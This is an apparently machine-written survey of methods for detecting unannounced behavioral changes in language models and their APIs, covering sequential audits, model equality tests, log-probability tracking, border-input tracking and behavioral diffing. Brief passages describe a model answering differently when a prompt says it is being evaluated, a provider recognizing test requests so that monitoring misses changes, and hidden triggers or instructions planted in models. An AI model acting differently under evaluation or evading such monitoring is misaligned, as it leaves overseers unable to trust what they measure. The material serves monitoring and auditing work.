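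Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that an operator can check as often as they like. It needs a score between 0 and 1 for one behavior, such as toxicity, and a tolerance, *ε*, for harmless change. Both releases answer the same prompts, one prompt at a time, and the test works like a series of bets that their scores differ.

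The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After each prompt, the test multiplies the wealth by

*S* = (1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)) / exp(*ε*)

Here *b* is the old release's score and *b*′ is the new one's. The function *φ* is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to recognize which scores are more typical of the old release. When it predicts well, the wealth grows. Dividing by exp(*ε*) slightly reduces the wealth at every bet, so differences within the tolerance do not increase it on average. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

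Suppose the tolerance is zero and each prompt multiplies the wealth by either 1.2 or 0.8. If the releases behave the same, both outcomes are equally likely, and the expected wealth stays at 1. If the bettor wins 60% of the time, the wealth typically grows by about 2% per prompt and reaches 20 after about 150 prompts.

Ville's inequality provides this guarantee. If a bettor's expected wealth never exceeds 1, the chance that their actual wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit covers the whole series of bets, so checking the wealth after every prompt does not raise the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

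### How many prompts did the test need?

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change in toxicity. They created ten versions of Llama 3 8B by training it on unsafe answers, and compared each with the original. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time, and it detected more heavily changed ones with fewer prompts. When they compared each of three unchanged models with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

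In a translation test, 100 prompts were enough to distinguish Llama 3 from a specialized multilingual model in nearly all of 32 runs. This was an easy case because the models' average translation scores were far apart, at 0.17 and 0.30. A few hundred prompts can reveal a large change, but a subtle one may take thousands. Partly because so many full answers are expensive, researchers have also built cheaper tests for monitoring remote models.

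These experiments are only indirect evidence about prompt edits, because every change the test was meant to detect involved different weights. Richter and colleagues used configuration changes to set the tolerance, *ε*. For toxicity, they used the difference caused by new sampling settings, and for translation, the difference between a simple prompt and one with examples. An operator who wants to detect a bad prompt edit needs another reference, such as the difference caused by neutral rewordings.

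The tolerance is also hard to interpret. It measures how well a particular neural network can tell the two sets of scores apart, and for some models the estimated distance kept growing as the network received more data. A shop manager can decide whether a 2-point drop in correct refunds is acceptable, but would struggle to judge whether an *ε* of 0.0038 is. The researchers also caution that the test is not designed for very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

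### Where the guarantee ends

The 5% limit covers one continuous series of bets. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that it does not automatically cover a monitor that starts a new series at each of many possible change times and reacts to whichever series is highest. The operator has to divide the allowed 5% among the series or make another correction.

If a monitor uses last week's answers as its baseline, a change is visible only until both weeks' answers come from the new release. After that, a monitor that keeps no older evidence may miss it. A fixed baseline of answers from an approved release avoids this problem, but a difference may then come from either a server change or an edit to the prompt or corpus.

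Live conversations add another complication because customers' questions also change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that what a monitor observes can shift because of changes in prompts, user populations, retrieval corpora, or the model. Using a fixed set of questions removes the first two causes.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real data may violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) studied monitors of this general kind on real forecasts, not on language models. One group of detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs, whatever the threshold. The paper recommends publishing any such guarantee together with the number of alarms raised on data known to be clean. For a language model, an operator can get clean data by comparing two runs of the old release.

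A change in the judge can also set off an alarm. If an update makes an LLM judge stricter, every release will seem to get worse. Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. A change in the product cannot affect those scores, so a shift in them must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the monitor identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. For a single comparison of two releases, it is simpler to have the same version of the judge score both sets of answers at the same time.

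## Can outsiders notice a change that nobody announced?

Outsiders can detect tiny changes to the model behind an API, in some cases for less than a dollar a year. Customers can save the model's answers, but they cannot inspect the provider's files or run the old release again. Researchers have tested detection methods mostly on changes to the weights, and monitoring one interface cannot detect an edit that affects only another product.

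### ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023, many users suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind it. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composites fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

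The drop in programming performance came from formatting. The June version wrapped its code in markers that display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the success rate was 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version. The programs had improved, but the prompt had asked for code only, and a customer whose software ran the answers directly would have seen 90% of them fail.

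The result on prime numbers depended on which numbers were tested. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the first version of the study, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. It tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". The revised study, which gives the figures above, includes 500 composites, and the March version classified about 70% of them correctly. The results probably differ because the response used only composites without small factors, while more than half of a random selection of composites are even and therefore easy to classify.

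The study's opinion survey is better evidence of drift because it includes a baseline. GPT-3.5 changed about 27% of its answers between March and June, compared with 2.8% when the researchers ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice. However, OpenAI had dated the two versions differently, so the study measured the effect of a known update and did not test whether an outsider could detect an unannounced one. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

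### Comparing samples of text

To detect an unannounced change, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of answers to the same prompts. The older sample can come from the same API at an earlier date or, for an open model, from a copy that the tester runs. The similarity of two answers, *k*, is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the samples is then

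*k*(old, old) + *k*(new, new) − 2 *k*(old, new)

where each term is an average over pairs of answers. If nothing has changed, old answers match new ones as often as they match each other, and the distance is close to zero. A permutation test, like the one in Prompt Detective, shows whether a larger distance could be due to chance.

Comparing answers position by position takes little computation but is crude. If each word is one token, "Refund approved today" and "Refund approved soon" match in two of three positions. "Sure, refund approved today" doesn't match the first answer in any position, because the added word shifts all the others. A new instruction to begin with a friendly word could therefore produce a large distance between the old and new answers without changing any decision.

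With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. One endpoint's answers differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

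The test does not always work this well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% expected by chance.

### Watching the probabilities of one token

A returned token contains little information about the probabilities behind it. If the probability of a token rises from 30% to 33%, a tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 3,800 answers from before the change and 3,800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Some APIs also return log probabilities for the most likely tokens, so the same change can be visible after a few requests.

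Chauvin and colleagues use these values in a method called log-probability tracking. They send the letter "x", request a single token of output, and record the 5 to 20 log probabilities that come with it. Since the values vary slightly between identical requests, they repeat this several times in each period and average the results for each token. The test statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

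where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s average log probabilities in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. A permutation test again provides the *p*-value.

The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to share details, so the researchers could not confirm what had happened.

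The method's main weakness is that providers often don't support the requests it needs. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also ruled out one-token requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter by requiring at least 16 tokens of output.

### Why a tie reveals a small change

B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking, 2026), a newer method from Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the first token of each answer. It relies on border inputs, for which two or more tokens are tied or nearly tied as the most likely first token.

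Suppose only two tokens are possible and the first one's score is higher by a gap *g*. At temperature *T*, its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*/*T*)). The table shows what happens when a small change to the model widens the gap by 0.01.

| Gap before and after | First token's probability at *T* = 1 | First token's probability at *T* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.01 (a tie) | 50.0% → 50.2% | 50% → 99.995% |
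| 2 → 2.01 (no tie) | 88.1% → 88.2% | 100% → 100% (rounded) |

At a low temperature, the change makes one of the tied tokens practically disappear. Without a tie, the same token wins before and after, and the change is invisible. More generally, for two tokens, the strength of the signal relative to the random noise in one answer is

*p*(1 − *p*) *δ*² / *T*²

where *p* is the first token's probability and *δ* is the small change in the gap. With a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) is ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than *T*², and the ratio falls to zero.

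Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and server load make near-ties vary between runs even at temperature 0. B3IT makes use of this variation as follows:

1. Send many very short inputs, usually one token long, three times each at temperature 0. Keep those that return at least two different first tokens, and stop after finding five.
2. Send each of the five inputs 50 times and record the tokens that come back.
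3. At each later check, send each input three times.
4. Raise an alarm if, for any input, a token appears in one period but not in the other.

With so few answers, the rule in step 4 would cause many false alarms. A perfectly tied input returns the same token three times in a row 25% of the time, so at least one of five such inputs would do this in 76% of checks. The experiments instead measured how far the tokens' shares had moved and averaged this distance over the inputs. With three answers per perfectly tied input, the average distance is 0.25 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if one token has disappeared.

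### Detection quality, cost and coverage

To compare methods, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. They altered small open models by fine-tuning them on anywhere from a single example to a few thousand, pruning them (deleting some of their weights), or adding random noise to the weights. The score is the AUC, the probability that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

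| Experiment | Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Five models | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Five models | Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Nine models | B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Nine models | Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 | 0.88 | $67 |

The two experiments used different models and ranges of changes, so their scores are not directly comparable. In the second, Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61 on B3IT's budget. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the model had changed by just one fine-tuning step on one example.

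Border inputs were common. The researchers searched 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. The method could not work on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four, a rule that would miss a brief fault. Eight endpoints met this rule. One change matched the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Two others involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had also replaced that month, and the researchers suspect that two other providers made the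 same swap. The remaining five have no known explanation. The confirmed case is good evidence that the method works on live services, but replacing a whole model is a far larger change than most configuration edits.

### Would these methods detect a new prompt?

Both papers by Chauvin and colleagues list system prompt edits among the changes to detect, but every altered model in their controlled tests had different weights. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also lists system prompts as a possible cause of change but doesn't test them. Its monitor sends 800 short requests per check and compares embeddings of the answers. It detected a new model, new serving software and quantization at the next hourly check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

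A new system prompt would probably also trigger an alarm. The prompt comes before the letter "x" in the model's input, so editing it can shift the scores of all possible next tokens and break a tie. But none of these studies measured how often this happens.

The most direct evidence comes from a study that counts detecting a new system prompt as an error. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to catch providers who secretly substitute another model, without accusing honest ones who only add a system prompt. They added system prompts to five models without changing the weights. Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in 67% of cases, and RUT, which checks whether the answers are as predictable to the original model as its own would be, did so in 53%. For detecting behavioral drift, these alarms are correct. However, adding a whole prompt is a bigger change than editing one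 line, so the detection rate for ordinary edits is probably lower.

Wang and colleagues' own test uses a model's choice among tools that do the same job, such as calendar tools from different companies, rather than the text it writes. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of models they compared, but flagged a change only 7% of the time when they added a system prompt. An outsider could run this test alongside one based on text. If the text changes but the tool choices do not, new instructions are a more likely explanation than a new model.

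Some audits are designed to ignore prompt changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats default system prompts and sampling settings as legitimate differences between honest providers. After the researchers raised the alarm thresholds to allow for these differences, Model Equality Testing and RUT never detected a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts the individual answers that remain surprising. It detected this kind of substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But a prompt edit can also shift all the answers, so passing such an audit is little evidence that the instructions stayed the same.

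The input token count an API reports is a simpler clue. If a one-letter message counts as 300 tokens, the provider has probably added instructions. Wang and colleagues used token counts as an independent check on endpoints run by other companies. A replacement prompt of the same length would not change the count, though. The search for border inputs excluded endpoints that reported more than ten input tokens for a single letter, so it probably left out many with hidden prompts.

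None of these methods is suited to detecting changes to a document collection. A request sent directly to a model involves no search, and even in a product that searches, the letter "x" is unlikely to retrieve the refund policy. An outsider would have to ask about refunds and compare the answers over time.

### What an alarm leaves open

These methods are so sensitive that they also detect changes that may not matter to anyone. Log-probability tracking once detected a change in the names of the returned tokens while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a Parasail endpoint, and the provider confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Neither alarm is evidence that the answers got worse.

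The size of a difference is a weak guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared programming answers from different providers, the distance between the texts explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test, B3IT, to decide when to run a more thorough one. After an alarm, B3IT may need new border inputs because the old ones may no longer produce ties.

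The lack of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing changed, either. A provider could make answers shorter without changing their first token. It could also recognize the test requests and keep giving them the old response.

### Changes outside the monitored interface

Both papers by Chauvin and colleagues cite the 2025 changes to Grok's instructions as a reason to monitor APIs. But a monitor of xAI's API would have missed the July fault, which according to xAI affected only the bot on X. A monitor of Anthropic's API would also have missed the three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026.

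An outsider monitoring an app has to send questions through the app itself. This rules out B3IT if the app does not let users set the temperature or see the first token separately. Outsiders can still compare whole answers, but the test has to reproduce the way people use the product. For example, a monitor that opened a new session for every question would have missed the Claude Code bug in resumed sessions.

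### What published prompts add

A published prompt shows the exact wording of an edit, which an alarm cannot. Outsiders can compare two versions without sending any requests, then run both on the same model to measure the effect, as The New York Times did with Grok. They can also examine an edit that affects too few conversations for a general monitor to detect.

Checking a published system prompt for changes works only if the published text is complete, and xAI and Anthropic have both left out instructions that their products used. An unchanged published prompt therefore does not prove that the full instructions stayed the same.

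## How can differences that nobody thought to test for be found?

A regression suite misses changes that nobody wrote a test for, and the permutation test that Kröger and Barkett used can detect such changes but not describe them. Behavioral diffing can produce a description. An operator gives the same prompts to the old and new releases, and a language model or another program compares the answers and proposes descriptions of how they differ, such as "the new release asks for an order number first". The operator then checks each proposal on prompts that weren't used to produce it.

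The check is needed because small samples contain accidental patterns. If three of the new release's twenty answers happen to begin with an apology and none of the old ones do, a language model comparing the two sets may list a more apologetic tone as a difference, and that difference may disappear in the next twenty answers.

An early method of this kind, *VibeCheck* (2024), proposes qualities called "vibes" from small samples of answers over several rounds. It then tests the ten best on new prompts, measuring whether judges agree about each vibe and whether the vibe predicts which model wrote an answer and which answer readers prefer.

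### Testing a description blind

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, added stricter statistical checks. Applied to two releases, their procedure is:

1. Group the prompts by topic, using an embedding model if the collection has no ready-made groups.
2. Have both releases answer every prompt with the same sampling settings.
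3. Split each group's prompts into one part for proposing differences and one for testing them.
4. Give a strong language model 20 answers from each release and ask it to describe the difference in about 100 words.
5. Give a second, cheaper model this description and one answer from the test part, without revealing which release wrote it. The model rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the old release. Repeat this with many answers, half from each release.
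6. Keep the description if the old release's answers score higher than chance would explain, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of descriptions.

A description's strength is its AUC, which here is the probability that a random answer from the old release scores higher than a random answer from the new one. Suppose three old answers score 90, 70 and 40, and three new ones score 60, 30 and 20. The old answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A description that gets the two releases backwards would have an AUC below 0.5, the level of guessing, and fail the test.

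A description can pass the test and still be partly wrong. Any detail that helps to identify the release makes a description more likely to pass, so descriptions tend to combine tone, style and content, and one accurate part can be enough for the whole to pass. Pope and colleagues therefore have a language model summarize the recurring themes at the end, but they do not test those themes.

The language models that wrote and tested the descriptions cost about 9 cents per description. A comparison with 135 topic groups would cost about $12, plus the cost of generating the answers.

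### Recovering 36 added instructions

Pope and colleagues first tested the procedure on differences they had created with instructions alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered prompts with and without a passage telling it to answer like a certain kind of person, such as someone "interested in music" or "politically conservative", and not to mention the instruction. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the experiment directly tests whether diffing can find the effect of added instructions.

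The prompts asked whether the model would make certain statements, grouped into the same 36 categories as the personas. For each persona, the researchers looked only at the 35 groups about other subjects, and they repeated the experiment four times. On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups produced a description that passed the blind test. In every run, at least one of these descriptions identified the added persona, and on average 65% of the 35 groups produced one that did.

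In one example, the model had to answer as a believer in Hinduism. When asked about a statement on same-sex attraction, it referred to the Vedas and dharma, while the unmodified model cited scientific understanding. The resulting description, that the modified model answered through a "Hindu-dharma lens", was correct.

| Descriptions | AUC on the topic that produced them | AUC on other topics |
|---|---|---|
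| All that passed | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Those that identified the persona | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Those that did not | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The small drop on other topics means that most descriptions captured a general change. But even descriptions that missed the persona had an AUC of 0.90, probably because every persona made the model speak as a person with opinions, while the unmodified model sometimes said that it was an AI and had none. A description of that contrast could separate the answers well without identifying the persona. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a description has captured the main effect of an edit.

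The standard for success in each run was also generous, because one correct description out of 35 was enough. When the added persona opposed LGBTQ rights, only 10% of the groups led to a matching description, probably because the model was reluctant to play this role. An operator who did not know the answer would have had to notice the three or four matching descriptions among 35. Other personas appeared only when a question touched on their subject. Support for gun rights, for example, was found in 46% of the groups, compared with 88% for a desire to influence the world.

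A language model classified each description as matching the persona or not. On a sample of 60, its labels agreed with one researcher's 83% of the time and with another's 77% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time. The 65% figure is therefore approximate.

### Comparing answers with a sparse autoencoder

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of proposing differences. They used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept another 500 for testing.

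In the first method, a language model reads both answers to each prompt and lists how they differ. Software uses embeddings to group similar observations, and the language model summarizes each group in one sentence. The method discards a group if fewer than 65% of its observations attribute the trait to the same model, because equal numbers of "A is longer" and "B is longer" don't show a consistent difference.

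The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that converts a language model's internal numbers into features that people can interpret. When a language model reads a token, it represents the token and its context as a long list of numbers, *x*. The individual numbers usually have no clear meaning. The autoencoder turns them into a much longer list, *a*, and then tries to rebuild the original:

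*a* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* so that *x̂* is close to *x* while most entries of *a* are zero. The function σ helps make entries zero, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a mention of dogs.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses features to compare collections of text. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the answers, so the method works even if the models that wrote them are accessible only through an API. For each of about 61,500 labeled features, software calculates the share of each release's answers in which the feature is active, then subtracts one share from the other. A language model then describes the largest differences. In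 the paper's experiments, using language models for the whole comparison cost two to eight times as much.

In one of these experiments, Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, once without a system prompt and once with the single line "[You are being evaluated]". With the line, the share of answers that showed structured thinking was 19 percentage points higher, and the share with formal definitions in an academic tone was 18 points higher. With so many answers, differences of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment did not test a neutral line of similar length, so the mention of evaluation may not have caused the whole effect.

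### How often a difference appears and how reliably

To test a description, Kempf and colleagues showed an LLM judge both answers to a new prompt. The judge chose the answer that fit the description better, or neither. If *r* is the number of prompts on which it chose the predicted model, *w* the number on which it chose the other one, and *n* the total, then

frequency = (*r* + *w*) / *n*

accuracy = *r* / (*r* + *w*)

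Suppose one description applies to 10% of prompts and is always right, while another applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. Both have an (*r* − *w*) / *n* of 10%, so a score that measures only this difference would rate them equally. A shop would want to treat them differently, because the first could be a new refusal to discuss certain refunds and the second a slightly friendlier tone.

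Kempf and colleagues used both methods to compare the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025. These are some of the differences they found:

| The preview version… | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses tables to organize information | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| uses more of the "\|" and "-" characters that form tables | Autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% |
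| structures answers with headings and distinct sections | Language model | 70.0% | 87.4% |
| uses more mathematical symbols in technical answers | Autoencoder | 78.7% | 18.8% |

The researchers then counted directly and found that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations in LaTeX, a format for typesetting mathematics, from 5.2% to 11.1%. These counts are stronger evidence than the judge's verdicts because they do not depend on a model's interpretation. Once diffing has revealed a simple difference like this, an operator can test for it with a count in the regression suite instead of a judge.

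The two methods found many of the same differences but described them at different levels. The language model's descriptions were about behavior, while the autoencoder's were often about individual characters. The autoencoder can also miss an obvious difference. Researchers had trained a version of Qwen 2.5 7B on risky financial advice, and its answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Only the language-model method reported that the answers were shorter.

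Many of the proposals for Gemini were weak. They averaged 63.4% accuracy with the language-model method and 72.3% with the autoencoder, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two retrained models in the study, both methods averaged more than 87%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the Gemini versions differed in subtler or more context-dependent ways. A small prompt edit may be closer to the Gemini case.

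True descriptions can also be trivial. When language models rated the proposed descriptions from 1 to 5 for interest, greater use of tables scored 1. But whether a difference is trivial depends on the product, and more tables would matter a great deal to a shop whose chat window cannot display them.

In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) suggest a more demanding test of a description: whether a reader can use it to predict the second model's answers from the first's. They tried this only on small classifiers that sort rows of a table into categories. For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, a language model given the description correctly predicted up to 80% of the second tree's outputs, but copying the first tree's answers would already be right 75% to 80% of the time. An operator who uses this test should therefore look mainly at the cases where the releases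 disagree.

### Methods that need more than the answers

Some methods compare probabilities instead of written answers. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) gave pairs of models the same existing texts and recorded the probability each model assigned to every word. They combined these probabilities with an embedding of the word in its context and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. This identified narrow contexts in which one model predicted better than the other, such as the word "were" in "if you were". The method can reveal differences that an average over all the text would hide, but a model that predicts existing text better may not answer customers better.

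Kempf and colleagues also found the tokens where two models' probabilities differed most, and had both models continue from there. The continuations differed mostly in formatting, such as whether headings used number signs or bold. Both approaches require token probabilities, which many APIs do not return. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the models' internal representations, which an operator who rents a model cannot see.

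### A hidden assumption that diffing missed

Kempf and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption. Both detected real but unintended side effects of the training: the retrained model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself.

The assumption did appear when the researchers asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal it. The researchers generated 200 answers to each of these prompts with both models. Judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of answers from either model, with no significant difference between them. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts had the same result. If the answers to the chosen prompts do not differ, no method that compares only those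 answers can find a difference between the models.

The judge was unreliable on this question too. Two answers advised modest clothing in Morocco, "especially for women", and the judge classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. Such inconsistent verdicts could have hidden the behavior even if it had been more common.

Another result from Pope and colleagues shows that the choice of prompts can determine whether a difference is found. They examined a model that researchers had retrained to forget the Harry Potter books. With prompts about personality and values, none of 135 descriptions passed the blind test. With unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, an average of 10 out of 50 descriptions passed, and these described the retrained model's answers as vaguer, less complete and less accurate. An operator who used only the first set of prompts would have missed these side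 effects.

System prompts also affect some questions much more than others. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) measured how much of the variation in the similarity of answers came from the choice of system prompt. The share was 42.9% for grade-school mathematics problems, which a model can explain in many styles, and 1.7% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which most questions have one standard answer. A knowledge test may therefore be a poor way to detect the effects of a new prompt.

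### Agents that choose their own questions

An AI agent can look for differences by writing its own prompts instead of relying on a fixed set. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a simple agent that does this. It starts from one ordinary request, sends prompts to both models, receives up to five answers from each per prompt, and chooses what to try next. After at most ten turns, it must report a difference or state that it found none.

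The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting request each time. The agent rarely reported a difference when both models were the same. When it compared Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found a difference that few people would think to test for. The newer model kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne".

The team also tested hidden instructions, such as replying in French whenever a prompt had fewer than 30 words. The model received the instruction only if another model confirmed that the condition applied. In one run, the agent reported that the model answered in French to prompts of up to about 175 characters, which is close to the real rule. Overall, the agent was better at finding what had changed than what conditions triggered the change. This is a serious limitation for an operator, who needs to know which customers a change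 affects.

For a harder test, the team rewrote some of a model's answers to make them about 10% longer, reverse their use of LaTeX, or change the indentation of Python code. An agent that could compare the altered model with the original almost always did better than one that saw only the altered model. In one case, the indentation changed only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The comparing agent found the new indentation but not its connection with animals. The agent that saw only the altered model instead reported that the model tended to call cats and dogs "Barnaby".

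The agent chose its own questions but still missed Gemma's assumption about the user's gender. Like the methods with fixed prompts, it found other differences, such as shorter answers with less formatting. The team suspects that retraining a model to have one odd behavior often causes side effects that are easier to notice than the behavior itself. Adding an instruction does not change the weights, so it may cause fewer side effects, but this experiment did not test that.

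### How small a change can diffing find?

The personas were an easy test because each could affect the answer to almost any question about opinions. Ordinary edits usually change less. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants revised a default instruction, and the researchers compared the model's outputs on 20 new questions before and after the revision. On average, revisions changed 3.25 of the 20 outputs with a standard interface and 4.25 with a tool for building a test set alongside the prompt. Four participants' revisions with the standard interface changed none of the outputs.

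A formula from Pope and colleagues shows why this matters. To have an 80% chance of confirming a single description at the 5% level, the blind test needs about

*N* ≈ 2.06 / (AUC − 0.5)²

judgments, half of them on answers from each release. Suppose an edit visibly changes a share *s* of the new release's answers. Even if the judge recognizes every changed answer, it can only guess about the rest, so the AUC is 0.5 + *s*/2.

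| Share of answers that change | AUC | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 33 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 206 |
| 5% | 0.525 | 3,300 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 20,600 |

The persona experiment used 80 judgments per description, which would usually be too few to detect a difference when an edit changes a fifth of the answers. Testing many descriptions at once requires even more judgments per description.

A judge that sees both answers and can choose "neither" is much better at confirming rare differences, because prompts on which nothing changed no longer add noise. In the experiment with risky financial advice, the description of harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%), and the judge chose the retrained model all 17 times. If the judge had been equally likely to choose either model, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 130,000. The method still has to propose the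 right description first, which is difficult if the behavior rarely appears in the answers used to generate proposals.

The choice of judge also affects how many descriptions of differences pass validation. When Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model before and after editing ten facts in its weights, an average of 29 descriptions passed with Qwen3-Next as the judge, 17 with GPT-5 nano and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With all three judges, this change was harder to detect than extensive retraining on reasoning and easier to detect than the removal of knowledge about Harry Potter. Diffing may therefore give a rough idea of how large a change is, but the number of validated descriptions is not a count of the actual differences.

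None of these studies compared two versions of a document collection. General prompts would probably work badly for this, because most questions do not retrieve the changed documents. An operator could first run a large set of past customer questions through the old and new indexes, without generating answers, and keep the questions for which the retrieved passages differ. Comparing answers only for those questions would avoid using most of the judgments on cases that the update could not have affected.

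## How should a new prompt or corpus be tested before release?

An operator can run the same test cases on the old and new releases, compare the results for each kind of case, and then try the new release on a small share of customers. If the results get worse, the operator can restore the old prompt and documents, separately and together, to find the cause.

### Why neither one failure nor the average is enough

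An AI assistant's answers vary between runs, so one failed regression test isn't enough to conclude that someone has introduced a bug. In ordinary software it usually is, because the same input should give the same output. Engineers working on ordinary software can also skip tests that don't run the code they changed, but they can't rule out tests this way when they add a line to a system prompt, because that line is part of every request.

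Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, proposed a different standard after studying five GPT-3.5 models, all now obsolete. They used four prompts to make the models label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and treated every pair of models as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong. Even when an update raised overall accuracy, at least one correct label became wrong 87.9% of the time, so requiring every case to pass would block almost every update.

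The overall average does not show where the errors fall. In one of the two datasets, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the cases but 90% of the regressions. Those errors matter most to a company that wants to find abuse. The researchers therefore recommended testing each slice of the data separately and failing a release only when a slice's score changes by more than a set threshold.

They also found that 63.8% of the regressions occurred in cases where the model had given the same label in all 20 repeated runs. Dropping apparently stable cases to save money would have hidden many of these regressions.

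Slice size is a compromise between keeping scores stable and detecting changes in specific kinds of cases. In a slice of 20 refund cases, one changed result moves the score by five points, so random variation alone can push the change past a tight threshold. The score for a slice of 200 cases is more stable, but if the slice mixes refunds with delivery questions, an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other.

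### How CASPER looks for affected slices

Running a whole suite is expensive when an AI agent works through many steps on each case. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, developed a method that runs a sample first. They tested it on a coding agent and 500 real software problems. The method has five steps:

1. Run the old release on all 500 cases and measure ten features of the agent's work, such as the share of steps it spends on testing.
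2. Divide the cases into slices of 5 to 19. A search algorithm looks for slices in which the agent worked in a similar way and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed.
3. Run one to four cases from each slice on the new release.
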